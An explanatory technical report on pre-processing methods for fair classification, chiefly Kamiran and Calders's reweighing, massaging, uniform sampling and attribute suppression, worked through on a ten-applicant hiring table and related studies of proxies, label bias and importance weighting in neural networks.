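# Reweighing, massaging and resampling training data for fair classification, and their need for pooled records

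## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Reweighing, massaging and resampling alter training data so that a classifier trained on it gives two groups of people, such as men and women, similar rates of good outcomes. Reweighing attaches a weight to each record, massaging changes the recorded outcome of a few people, and resampling copies some records and deletes others. The methods come from Eindhoven University of Technology, where Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders introduced massaging in *Classifying without discriminating* (2009). Reweighing appeared the same year in a workshop paper they wrote with Mykola Pechenizkiy, and resampling followed in 2010. Kamiran and Calders's *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011, dated 2012 in the printed journal) brought the methods together and tested them against each other.

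The methods in this report concern binary classification. An organisation holds records of past cases. Each record has some features (such as a degree, an age or a type of job) and a label with two possible values, one of which the person would much prefer, such as "hired" rather than "rejected". A learning algorithm searches for a rule that reproduces the labels from the features, and the organisation applies that rule, called the classifier, to new people. The usual measure of performance is accuracy, the share of cases in which the classifier's output matches the recorded label.

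This procedure does not distinguish good reasons for past decisions from bad ones. If an employer rejected women it would have hired had they been men, a rule that also rejects them will match the employer's records better than one that doesn't.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them to training data on purpose. In one dataset, of US census records, the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They relabelled a fifth of the high-earning women in the training data as low earners and left the test data unchanged. With the original labels, the model correctly identified high-earning men more often than high-earning women, by 8 percentage points. The gap grew to 21 points after the change, and to 52 when four fifths of the high-earning women were relabelled. In an employment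 dataset split by ethnicity, the gap started at 5 points, stayed there after the same one-fifth change, and reached only 9 when every positive label in the disadvantaged group was changed. Ceccon and colleagues link the difference between the datasets to proxies, features that carry information about a person's group, which were much stronger in the census data.

### Ten job applicants

Kamiran and Calders explain their methods on a small example, ten people who applied for jobs:

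| No. | Sex | Ethnicity | Highest degree | Job type | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | Native | High school | Board | Hired |
| 2 | M | Native | University | Board | Hired |
| 3 | M | Native | High school | Board | Hired |
| 4 | M | Non-native | High school | Healthcare | Hired |
| 5 | M | Non-native | University | Healthcare | Rejected |
| 6 | F | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected |
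| 7 | F | Native | High school | Education | Rejected |
| 8 | F | Native | None | Healthcare | Hired |
| 9 | F | Non-native | University | Education | Rejected |
| 10 | F | Native | High school | Board | Hired |

Sex is the protected attribute here (also called the sensitive attribute), a characteristic on which decisions should not depend. Men are the favoured group and women the deprived group, which means only that men have the higher rate of the desirable label in the data. Sex and outcome divide the applicants into four cells: four hired men, one rejected man, two hired women and three rejected women.

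The disparity is the favoured group's rate of desirable outcomes minus the deprived group's:

disparity = 4/5 − 2/5 = 0.8 − 0.4 = 40 percentage points

A classifier's disparity is the result of the same subtraction, using its predictions instead of the recorded outcomes, on records that were not used in training. A classifier that reproduced the table perfectly would have an accuracy of 100% and a disparity of 40 points.

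Kamiran and Calders use a difference rather than a ratio because a standard statistical test of unequal treatment starts from the difference between two proportions, and the size of that difference is easy to interpret. They concede that one could make a similar case for other measures. As a ratio, the women's hiring rate is half the men's. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, mention an "80% rule" from the legal literature that sets the threshold at 0.8. Ten people are too few to prove anything about a real employer. If six jobs were assigned at random among five men and five women, the men would get four or more of them about 26% of the time.

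Kamiran and Calders call the disparity "discrimination", though it is only a difference between two hiring rates. Everyone who applied for a board job got one, including the woman, while all three applicants for education jobs were women and were rejected. In healthcare, the only woman was hired and one of the two men was not. So within each type of job the women did no worse than the men, and the whole 40-point gap comes from which jobs people applied for. Whether that excuses the gap depends on facts about the employer that the measure doesn't include, such as why nobody got an education job. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge this problem at the end of their article. They think a car insurer may acceptably turn away more men than women if the reason is the number of past accidents, and they leave a measure that allows for such explanations to future work.

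### Equal selection rates, unequal errors

Demographic parity is the condition that a classifier gives both groups the desirable outcome at the same rate, or in other words that its disparity is zero. With Ŷ = 1 for a positive prediction:

P(Ŷ = 1 | man) = P(Ŷ = 1 | woman)

The condition does not depend on who deserved the outcome. Taking that into account requires an error rate. The most important one here is the false negative rate, the share of truly positive cases that the classifier marks negative. Within each group, it is P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1), where Y = 1 means that the case is truly positive. The gap that Ceccon and colleagues measured is in the share of high earners that a model correctly identifies. That share is 100% minus the false negative rate, so the groups' false negative rates differ by the same amount.

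A classifier can satisfy demographic parity and still make very different errors in the two groups. Take 100 men and 100 women, with 50 suitable people in each group:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Suitable | 50 | 50 |
| Selected | 50 | 50 |
| Selected and suitable | 50 | 25 |
| False negative rate | 0% | 50% |

The selection rates are identical. But the classifier selects exactly the suitable men, while among the women it does no better than chance. It rejects half of the suitable women and selects unsuitable women in their place. Hardt and colleagues warn that this can happen unintentionally when the training data contain few or no people from one of the groups.

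When the groups differ in their true rates, even a very good classifier can satisfy one of the two kinds of equality and fail the other. Suppose the six people hired in the ten-applicant table were the six who could do the job. A classifier that selects six people and satisfies demographic parity has to take three men and three women. At best, it takes three of the four suitable men, both suitable women and one unsuitable woman, so its false negative rate is 25% for men and zero for women. A perfect classifier has a false negative rate of zero in both groups but fails demographic parity by 40 points. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in demographic parity, because it rules out perfect prediction. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of breast cancer, which is more common in women than in men, so equal rates of positive predictions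 would be the wrong goal.

A false negative rate is only as reliable as the labels behind it, so comparing error rates is not always the better choice. "Hired" in the table records the employer's decision. If the employer rejected suitable women, those women do not count as missed cases, and a classifier can repeat every one of those rejections and still have a false negative rate of zero. This is why Ceccon and colleagues see demographic parity as most useful where reliable labels are hard to get, as in employment and credit, and error rates as more useful in fields like healthcare, where the labels are reasonably accurate and a missed diagnosis does great harm.

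### Where the correction takes place

Reweighing, massaging and resampling are pre-processing methods, which change the training data before an ordinary learning algorithm uses them. In-processing methods change the training, for example by adding a penalty for unequal treatment to the objective the algorithm minimises. Post-processing methods adjust a finished model's predictions, for example by setting a different cut-off score for each group.

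In-processing is the most popular approach among researchers. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), a survey of 341 publications, counts 212 that use it, 123 that use pre-processing and 56 that use post-processing, with some using more than one. The advantage of pre-processing is that it works with almost any classifier, because it requires no change to the learning algorithm.

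### The situations the methods were meant for

Kamiran and Calders had three situations in mind, and they differ in whether the labels are wrong.

One reason training data can produce unfair classifiers is that it records biased past decisions. For example, an employment bureau wants to partly automate how it matches candidates to jobs, but its historical data comes from companies that systematically preferred white men for senior board positions. The labels reflect both the companies' prejudice and their legitimate interests, and the bureau wants to learn only the legitimate interests.

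Labels can also come from inconsistent sources. For example, several researchers may survey patients in different hospitals, using vague questions such as whether the patient is anxious. If the researcher who covers the Eindhoven area sees anxiety more readily than the others do, a model will learn to associate Eindhoven with anxiety. Region plays the part of the protected attribute here, and the problem can arise without anyone being treated unfairly. The correction depends on a judgement that the gap comes from the researchers and not from the patients. If people in Eindhoven really are more anxious, the correction removes a real difference from the data.

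In the last situation, the labels may be correct. A borrower who loses a job is more likely to keep up the mortgage if relatives can help. A bank can't easily observe this, but if family support correlates with ethnicity, using ethnicity as a proxy can make the bank's predictions of risk more accurate. Doing so is still illegal. Kamiran and Calders quote Turner and Skidmore, who wrote about mortgage lending for the Urban Institute, an American research organisation: "But it is still discrimination, and it is illegal." Car insurance is similar. Men have more accidents, yet the European Court of Justice ruled in 2011 that insurers could no longer charge women less. In cases like these, the law requires removing the disparity even though this makes predictions less accurate.

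### What the methods assume

Kamiran and Calders define the goal as the most accurate classifier whose disparity is zero. They measure accuracy as agreement with the recorded labels, even though those labels may be biased, because any other measure would require guessing which records have the wrong label, and the evaluation would then favour whichever method made the same guess. That seems right for comparing methods. But when the past decisions were biased, some of the measured drop in a method's accuracy may come from correctly disagreeing with wrong labels.

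They also assume that the protected attribute is available during training but that the finished classifier does not use it. Using an applicant's sex to offset an earlier bias would be reverse discrimination, which could be hard to defend in court, and it would make decisions depend on the attribute they are supposed to ignore. This assumption rules out separate cut-offs for men and women. It also means that the training data must include each person's protected attribute.

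Finally, the overall rate of positive decisions should stay about where it was. A bank has only so much money to lend and a university only so many places. In the ten-applicant table this fixes the number of hires at six, so a disparity of zero means three men and three women: one more woman gets a job and one man loses his. Kamiran and Calders prove what this costs for a classifier that starts out perfect. The smallest possible loss of accuracy is

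2 × (deprived group's share of the records) × (favoured group's share) × (reduction in disparity)

which for the table is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 40 = 20 percentage points, or two decisions out of ten. The factor of 2 is there because every extra yes in one group requires an extra no in the other.

### Pooled data and federated learning

The methods take a pooled dataset as input, with all the training records, including group and label, stored in one place. Federated learning, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, trains a model without pooling the records. The data holders, here called parties, may be a few hospitals or banks or a very large number of phones. In each round, a central server sends the current model to the parties, each party trains it further on its own records, and each sends back only the updated model or the changes to it. The server combines these, usually as a weighted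 average, and sends out the result for the next round. According to *Federated Learning* (2025), a briefing from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), training continues for a fixed number of rounds or until the model performs well enough.

The term "federated learning" has recently begun to cover systems in which training records leave the device. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a new system at Google in which phones upload their records, in encrypted form, to sealed server hardware that can decrypt them only for programs published in advance. Ordinary federated learning leaves the records where they are, which causes problems for reweighing, massaging and resampling. *AFed* (2025), a paper on fairness in federated training, points out that existing methods for removing bias assume central access to the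 data, whereas in federated learning each party can see only its own records and the server does not know how the data are distributed.

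## Deleting the protected attribute, and why the gap often remains

The simplest way to keep a classifier from using people's sex is to delete sex from the data before training. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as fair in this sense if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes.

Other features often carry much of the same information, so Kamiran and Calders also tried a longer version, which they call suppression:

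1. Delete the protected attribute.
2. Find the remaining feature that correlates most strongly with it, and delete that too.
3. Train a classifier and measure its accuracy and disparity.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for as long as the lower disparity seems worth the lost accuracy.

The table below shows the procedure applied to the ten job applicants. Each row gives a rule that fits the employer's decisions as closely as the remaining features allow, along with its accuracy and disparity on the same ten people.

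| Features left | Rule | Accuracy | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity, degree, job type | Reject education applicants and non-native graduates | 100% | 40 points |
| Ethnicity, degree | Reject non-native graduates | 90% | 20 points |
| Ethnicity | Reject all non-natives | 80% | 0 points |

Deleting sex alone does not change the decisions, because the other three features are enough to reproduce all ten. Job type has the strongest correlation with sex, and deleting it halves the disparity. Degree is next, and the rule that remains after deleting it hires three men and three women, but it does so by rejecting every non-native applicant, including the one the employer hired. Choosing which features to delete by their correlation with one protected attribute can worsen the disparity for another.

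### How a model rebuilds group membership

Suppose a bank has records of 200 loan applicants, half from an ethnic majority and half from a minority. Its loan officers approved 70% of the majority applicants and 30% of the minority applicants, wherever they lived. Most of the majority live in postcode A and most of the minority in postcode B:

| | Postcode A | Postcode B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority applicants | 80 (56 approved) | 20 (14 approved) |
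| Minority applicants | 20 (6 approved) | 80 (24 approved) |
| Approval rate | 62% | 38% |

The bank deletes ethnicity and trains a classifier on postcode alone. The most accurate rule is to approve everyone in A and nobody in B. This approves 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority, a gap of 60 points, compared with 40 in the officers' own decisions. The gap widens because a yes-or-no classifier turns a 62% chance of approval in A into a certainty. Deletion still helped a little, because with ethnicity available the most accurate rule would have approved the whole majority and none of the minority.

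Deleting postcode as well may not solve the problem. Postcode predicts the correct group for 80% of these applicants. If the bank has three features that are each this accurate, and their errors are independent, the majority prediction is correct about 90% of the time. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst call such cases "redundant encodings". It gives the example that the share of a user's friends who identify as gay men correlates strongly with the user's own sexual orientation.

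### The test on four datasets

Kamiran and Calders call the disparity that remains after deletion the redlining effect, named for American lenders' practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. They tested for it by training a decision tree with and without the protected attribute on otherwise unaltered data. A decision tree classifies cases through a series of questions about their features.

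| Dataset | Desirable label | Protected attribute | Disparity with it (points) | Disparity without it (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Good credit risk | Age | 11.09 | 9.32 |
| Census income | Income over $50,000 | Sex | 16.48 | 16.65 |
| Communities and crime | Low violent crime | Share of Black residents | 40.14 | 38.07 |
| Dutch census | High-level occupation | Sex | 34.91 | 17.92 |

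Deleting the protected attribute roughly halved the disparity in the Dutch census data and made little difference elsewhere. The German credit dataset has only 1,000 people, 190 of them aged 25 or younger, so different predictions for three or four of the younger group could account for the whole change in disparity there.

Deleting the protected attribute removes only the information that the model was using from it and could not get from other features. In the census income data, that was apparently very little. The "relationship" feature includes the values "husband" and "wife", and marriage is a strong predictor of the label. In the version of the data that Ceccon and colleagues used, 45% of married people earned more than $50,000, against 7% of the others. A tree that splits on relationship therefore gains little accuracy from also splitting on sex.

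The Dutch data differ in that occupation depends directly on sex, as well as on education and economic status, according to the statistical dependencies mapped in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021). In the data, 62.6% of men and 32.7% of women have a high-level occupation. With sex as a feature, the tree widened this 30-point gap to 35 points, much as the classifier in the postcode example did. When sex was removed, the other features only partly substituted for it.

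In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured how well sex can be recovered from what a model has learned in each dataset. They used the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.93 for census income and 0.77 for the Dutch census. They had first removed half of the women with the desirable label from each dataset, so the figures for the original data may differ somewhat.

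The strength of the proxies is only part of the explanation. Ceccon and colleagues could predict age group in the German credit data with an AUC of 0.79, close to the Dutch figure, but deleting age had little effect there. The survey of datasets found that the credit rating depends directly on the state of the applicant's checking account, but found no such direct link with age. The tree may have made little use of age even when it was available.

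### Proxies, wrong labels and missing people

Proxies matter most when the labels are biased. Ceccon and colleagues excluded the protected attribute from the inputs of all their models, so the 52-point gap in their relabelling experiment arose in a model with no direct information about anyone's sex.

Their study was designed to separate three possible causes of unfair predictions: wrong labels, proxies, and too few people from the disadvantaged group. It used five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images, and changed one thing at a time in the training data. The number of people from the disadvantaged group mattered surprisingly little. Removing 80% of the women from the census training data increased the gap between men and women in the share of high earners correctly identified from 8 percentage points to 9. Removing every woman raised it to 21, as did relabelling only a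 fifth of the high-earning women. In most of the other datasets, even removing the whole group had no clear effect.

To study proxies, they deleted the features most correlated with the protected attribute one by one and repeated the relabelling each time. In the two datasets they report, the census data and the employment data split by ethnicity, wrong labels widened the gap less as the proxies became weaker. The benefit was larger in the census data.

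Suppression may be more worth trying when the data contain a strong proxy for the protected attribute. In one test with marital status as the protected attribute, deleting the single most correlated feature from the census data sharply reduced the disparity. The same step barely changed the result in the employment data, where the proxies were weaker. But Ceccon and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell from the data alone whether a difference between groups comes from bias or is real.

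### What deleting proxies costs

Deleting more features lowered both disparity and accuracy in Kamiran and Calders's experiments, and almost all combinations of the other pre-processing methods and classifiers they tried on the census income data did better than this baseline. Accuracy fell because a proxy usually carries other information too. For example, a person's education may correlate with ethnicity and still be relevant to a job. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that group membership itself can also be informative, in which case deleting even the protected attribute alone lowers accuracy.

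Parikh and colleagues tested something close to the limit of this approach. They transformed each dataset so that as little information as possible about the group remained, and then predicted the original label:

| | Census income | Dutch census |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for the label, before and after | 0.89 → 0.79 | 0.90 → 0.71 |
| Disparity in points, before and after | 40 → 4 | 30 → 1 |

The transformation nearly achieved demographic parity but greatly reduced predictive performance. In the Dutch data it also widened the gap in error rates between men and women from 5 points to 31, which is why Parikh and colleagues argue that removing group information can create new bias. These cases are demanding because removing half the women with the desirable label had made the groups' rates of that label more unequal. The researchers also tried removing only the group information that remains among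 people with the same label. That preserved most of the performance (AUCs of 0.86 and 0.89) but left disparities of 17 and 27 points.

How much accuracy to give up is partly a legal question. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) argues that lenders should remove a proxy whenever doing so does not reduce accuracy. It also favours prohibiting a proxy when removing it would reduce accuracy only a little and discrimination a lot, and it proposes capping a model's proxy power.

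### Finding proxies and adjusting them

Suppression uses correlation to choose which features to remove, so it can miss a proxy that reveals group membership for only a few people. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) simulates a feature that has a special value for 1% of people. About 92% of those people belong to the group in question, compared with 20% of the whole population, but the correlation between the feature and group membership is only 0.19.

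Sharma's alternative is to divide a feature's values into regions and find the one where the group's share is highest. The feature counts as a proxy if that share reaches a threshold:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of the population, and B is the factor by which a value must raise the odds of membership to count as a proxy. The user chooses B. For a group that makes up 20% of the population, B = 19 gives a threshold of 83%. In the census income data, the test identified "husband" as a proxy for being male and "wife" for being female.

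Sharma also proposes adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it. A second model uses the non-proxy features to calculate a correction to each person's value. Its training penalises both large corrections and any region where the group remains concentrated. Training needs group data, but the finished system does not. In simulations, every adjusted proxy passed the test, and those that had been strong predictors kept 68% to 90% of their original contribution to the AUC.

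A milder test on real data used a 2018 survey of Californians, with income as the label and education as a proxy for membership in the category "some other race". Deleting education lowered the AUC from 0.896 to 0.887, and the adjusted feature kept 51% to 89% of that difference, depending on the strength of the adjustment. But education counted as a proxy only because Sharma set B at 3, which put the threshold at 28%. People in the "some other race" category made up 29% of those without a high-school diploma.

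The method handles one feature at a time, so features that each pass can still identify the group when combined. The experiments measure how well a feature identifies the group and how useful it is for prediction, but not the disparity in the final decisions. Sharma works for Upstart, a lending company that funded the research and has applied for patents on the method.

### The case for deletion, and the problem of checking it

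Deletion still has advantages. A bank can explain it to a customer in one sentence. It also avoids explicit use of the protected attribute, which matters because American law treats basing a decision on race or sex as a separate wrong from producing unequal results. And it can narrow the gap, as it did in the Dutch census, where it removed about half.

The most practical advantage of unawareness is that it requires no group data, so parties don't have to share any. Wang and colleagues note that European data protection law restricts the collection of data such as ethnic origin, and that many people prefer not to give it. An organisation that has never recorded its applicants' ethnicity can't reweigh its data by ethnicity, but it already meets the definition of unawareness.

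Deleting the protected attribute may not be enough legally. Kamiran and Calders cite Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also covers less favourable treatment based on a characteristic that generally belongs to people of one sex. They conclude that removing sex from a dataset does not satisfy the act.

The more basic objection is that nobody can directly check whether deletion worked without knowing which group each person belongs to. Kamiran and Calders could tell that deletion had halved the gap in one census and left it unchanged in another only because they still had data on everyone's sex for the evaluation. Suppression requires group data even earlier, to find the features that correlate with the protected attribute.

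Organisations sometimes infer group membership instead, for example from surnames and addresses. Jaenich, Moreo and Fabris (2025), in *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness*, warn that counting these inferred labels gives unreliable results when the population differs from the one used to build the inference model. They propose a more robust way to estimate group shares in search rankings. Even a fairly accurate estimator can hide a proxy. In Sharma's example, an estimator assigns a 90% probability of membership to every true member of a group and 10% to everyone else. If 95% of the people with some feature value belong to the group, the estimator puts their share at 86%. When the group is half the population and B is 19, the threshold is 95%, so the feature would wrongly pass.

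## Reweighing and uniform sampling: balancing the data with four counts

Reweighing keeps every feature and label and changes only how much each record counts during training. Kamiran and Calders calculate the weights from the sizes of the four cells, so the method needs no model of its own and has no settings to tune.

### Calculating the weights

Half of the ten job applicants are women, and six of the ten got a job. If sex and outcome were independent, hired women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants, but they make up 20%. Reweighing therefore gives each hired woman a weight of 30/20 = 1.5, so the two count as three people.

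In general, the weight of a cell is the share of the records it would have under independence, divided by the share it has:

W(s, y) = (N(s)/N × N(y)/N) ÷ (N(s, y)/N) = N(s) × N(y) / (N × N(s, y))

Here N is the number of records, N(s) the number in group s, N(y) the number with label y, and N(s, y) the number in group s with label y.

| Cell | Records | Calculation | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
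| Hired women | 2 | 5 × 6 / (10 × 2) | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 5 × 4 / (10 × 3) | 0.67 | 2 |
| Hired men | 4 | 5 × 6 / (10 × 4) | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 5 × 4 / (10 × 1) | 2 | 2 |

By weight, three of five women and three of five men now get a job, so the disparity is zero.

The same thing happens in any dataset with no empty cells. Multiplying a cell's size by its weight gives a weighted total of N(s) × N(y) / N. Three results follow:

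- Adding up a group's two cells gives N(s) × (N(+) + N(−)) / N = N(s), so each group keeps its size.
- Adding up the two cells with the same label gives N(y), so the overall positive rate stays the same.
- Dividing a group's positive cell by the group's size gives N(+)/N. This is the same number for both groups, so their difference is zero.

The weight also equals the overall rate of a label divided by its rate within the group. For example, 40% of all applicants but only 20% of the men were rejected, so a rejected man gets a weight of 2. Weights become large when a label is much rarer in one group than in the data as a whole.

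AIF360, an open-source toolkit from IBM, implements the method in a class called Reweighing. The user specifies the privileged and unprivileged groups (AIF360's terms for favoured and deprived). One function computes the weights from the training data, and another returns the dataset with the weights attached. The weights have no effect until the user passes them to a learning algorithm that accepts weights.

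### What a learning algorithm does with weights

Algorithms that work by counting records can add up weights instead. A decision tree uses counts to choose its questions and the label to predict at the end of each branch. A naive Bayes classifier uses them to estimate how common each feature value is among positive and negative records. In the original table, women are 33% of the hired applicants and 75% of the rejected ones, so being a woman makes a prediction of "hired" less likely. By weight, women are 50% of both groups, so sex on its own no longer affects the prediction.

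Regression models and neural networks learn by minimising a loss, which measures how far the predictions are from the labels. With weights, the loss becomes

L = (1/N) × Σ wᵢ × ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where wᵢ is the weight of record i and ℓ is the penalty for predicting f(xᵢ) when the label is yᵢ. In the example, a mistake about the rejected man costs as much as three equally large mistakes about rejected women.

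### Why balanced data can still give unbalanced predictions

The weights balance the labels in the training data, but the classifier is then applied to people who are not weighted. How much of its disparity disappears depends on what can be inferred from their features.

Reweighing works best on pure proxies. Postcode was one in the earlier example of 200 loan applicants, because it predicted approval only through its link to ethnicity. The formula gives a weight of 0.71 to approved majority and rejected minority applicants, and 1.67 to everyone else. By weight, the approval rate is then 50% in both postcodes, compared with 62% and 38% before, so postcode no longer helps a classifier predict approval.

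It does less when the features are informative about the label itself. Xi and Yu (2025), in *FairReweighing*, consider data in which people with the same label have similar features whichever group they belong to. They prove that a model trained with these weights then has the same error rates in both groups, at least on the training data. The selection rates can still differ. If p is a group's share of truly positive cases, its rate of positive predictions is

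p × (true positive rate) + (1 − p) × (false positive rate)

The true positive rate is 100% minus the false negative rate, and the false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the classifier marks positive. If both are the same in the two groups, only p differs, and subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

disparity of predictions = disparity of labels × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

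Although random guessing produces no disparity between groups, a classifier that predicts every label correctly reproduces all of the disparity in the labels. So the more accurately the features predict the label, the less reweighing can do for demographic parity.

Ionescu and colleagues found a partial reduction of this kind in simulations. In one set, 13.5% of one group and 10% of the other were truly positive. Weighting reduced the disparity in the predictions of a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, from 4.1 percentage points to 2.1, because the weights shift each group's predicted risk towards the overall rate. The formula also gives about 2.1 points for a model that, like theirs, detects just over 60% of the positive cases and raises few false alarms, although the simulated data meet Xi and Yu's condition only approximately.

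### Models that can fit every record

Weights can lose their effect if a model is flexible enough to reproduce every label. The earlier rule that reproduces all ten hiring decisions without using sex has zero weighted error whatever the weights are. A decision tree that grows until it fits every record can arrive at this rule with or without weights, and the disparity will be 40 points either way.

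Large neural networks are often in this position. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks with weight ratios of up to 256 to 1 between two classes. The weights clearly affected the networks early in training, but this effect faded, and for most ratios the final networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones.

The usual explanation is that many versions of a large network fit the training data perfectly, and training tends towards the one whose boundary has the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest records on either side. That boundary depends on where those records are and not on their weights. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) reports results that fit this account. When a straight line could separate the classes, simple models converged on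 the widest-margin boundary and the effect of the weights diminished, but the weights kept their effect when no line could separate the classes. Deep networks trained on an unbalanced set of photographs ended up the same with and without weights.

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain why weights nevertheless help at first. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, with 100 images of each of two digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but needed until step 183 for the two rare ones. With weights, it learned all four digits at a more even pace, and the results were balanced by step 70.

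They then analysed a simplified model mathematically. Without weights, the slowest distinction takes √R times as long to learn as the fastest, where R is the size of a common class divided by the size of a rare one. For R = 10, this ratio is 3.2. Weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size reduce it to 1.13, and keep it below about 1.41 however unbalanced the classes are. Training eventually reaches the same solution with or without weights, so the weights help only if training stops before then.

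Like early stopping, a penalty on large parameter values (L2 regularisation) can preserve some of the effect. Byrd and Lipton found that it did, but that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. According to Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, early stopping and a strong penalty both keep the parameters from growing without limit, so the network never reaches the widest-margin boundary. They caution that using these methods may not improve predictions on new data. Relying on either method also makes the strength of the fairness correction depend on a setting that people normally choose for other reasons.

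Another option is to retrain only the last layer of a large network, which leaves far fewer parameters to fit. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, show that weights still work there but have to be stronger than usual. Let π be the rare class's share of the records, r the ratio of common to rare records, and δ the number of parameters divided by the number of records. In their model, the weight on the rare class that equalises the two classes' error rates is

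r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

The usual weight is r alone. With a rare class of 20% and one parameter for every five records, r is 4 but the formula gives 7. If δ is greater than 2π, no weight is large enough. In experiments on photographs, smaller datasets also needed larger weights. The formula can't simply replace the one for reweighing, because it is for two classes instead of four cells and is designed to equalize error rates.

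Most of this evidence comes from image data and from weights that depend only on the label. Tables of personal data are less likely to cause the problem, because people with near-identical records often have different outcomes and a model of limited complexity can't fit them all. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, the weights changed the predictions of all six types of classifier, including gradient boosting and a small neural network. One test is to train the model with and without weights. If it reproduces almost every training label and the two versions have the same disparity on new data, the weights probably have no effect.

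### Uniform sampling

Not every learning algorithm accepts weights. For those that don't, Kamiran and Calders propose uniform sampling, which builds a new training set with the balance that the weights would have given:

1. Count the records in each cell.
2. Calculate each cell's target size, N(s) × N(y) / N, rounded to a whole number.
3. Draw that many records from the cell at random, with replacement, so that the same record can come up more than once.
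4. Combine the four samples and train on them as usual.

Their illustration has 40 records. The deprived group has 8 positive and 12 negative records, the favoured group has 12 positive and 8 negative, and the target for each of these four cells is 10. For the job applicants, the targets are three hired and two rejected people of each sex, so the only rejected man always appears twice. In a quarter of all samples, the three draws from the two hired women are all of the same woman, so the other's record is lost.

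On average, the number of copies of a record equals its weight, so sampling is meant to produce the same result as weighting, but it adds randomness. In the 40-record example, each record in a cell of 12 has a 42% chance of never being drawn, and each record in a cell of 8 has a 26% chance. On average, about 14 of the 40 records drop out, and which ones do varies from run to run, so it is sensible to repeat the procedure several times and see how much the results vary. In cells that have to grow, one can also keep every record once and draw only the extra copies at random.

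Because of these losses, weights seem the better choice wherever the algorithm accepts them. Stromberg and colleagues found some support for this in a related comparison with downsampling, which shrinks the common class to the size of the rare one. The best weights gave lower error than downsampling, especially when data were scarce.

In *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients*, An, Ying and Zhu (2020) reach the opposite conclusion for models that learn from small random batches of records, as neural networks usually do. A rare record with a large weight is absent from most batches and causes a sudden jump in the model's parameters when it appears. If a group makes up a share f of the data and should count as a share a, the main term in its contribution to the variance of the updates is proportional to a²/f with weighting, but only to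 a with resampling. For a group that is 10% of the data and should count as 60%, these values are 3.6 and 0.6. In a simulation with those shares, training with weights moved away from the best solution and settled on a worse one, while training with resampling stayed near the best.

The two findings are compatible because An and colleagues draw new records at every step, whereas in uniform sampling the records are drawn once before training and those left out are never used. Anyone training a network can get both advantages by drawing each batch with probabilities proportional to the reweighing weights. The choice should matter much less with weights as moderate as the job applicants' than it did in An and colleagues' simulation.

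### Several protected attributes

Balancing the data for one attribute can increase the disparity in another. Among the ten applicants, 83% of natives and 25% of non-natives were hired, a disparity of 58 points. After reweighing by sex, the weighted hiring rates are 89% and 18%, and the disparity grows to 70 points. It grows because the rejected man, whose weight is 2, is non-native, and both hired women, whose weights are 1.5, are native.

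The usual solution is to treat each combination of attributes, such as non-native women, as its own group and apply the same formula. *FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) defines its groups this way. Each additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of cells. With k such attributes, the method requires 2^(k+1) weights (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025, *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*), so sex, ethnicity and an age limit together require 16.

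Some of these cells may be empty. Sex, ethnicity and hiring outcome divide the job applicants into eight cells, two of which are empty because the employer hired all three native men and neither of the two non-native women. Reweighing can't increase the weight of hired non-native women if there aren't any, so their weighted hiring rate stays at zero. The rate for native men likewise stays at 100%. Reweighing therefore can't correct the most extreme disparities, and neither can uniform sampling, because it has nobody in those cells to copy.

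AIF360 lets users put several groups in one list, but its documentation describes each list as representing a single group. Listing several disadvantaged groups together therefore balances their combined rate but can leave differences among them.

### Small cells and large weights

When a cell has very few records, the result depends on who those people happen to be. In the ten-applicant table, two of the three healthcare applicants were hired, with a combined weight of 2.25. The third was the table's only rejected man, and his weight is 2, so hired and rejected healthcare applicants have almost equal weight.

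The problem can also occur in large datasets. Suppose that 20% of 10,000 people have the desirable label, but only five people in a group of 500 do. Each of the five gets a weight of 20, so together they count as 100 people. If they all live in the same town, the model may learn that living there is a qualification. The weights are also unstable. If one of the five had the other label instead, each of the remaining four would get a weight of 25.

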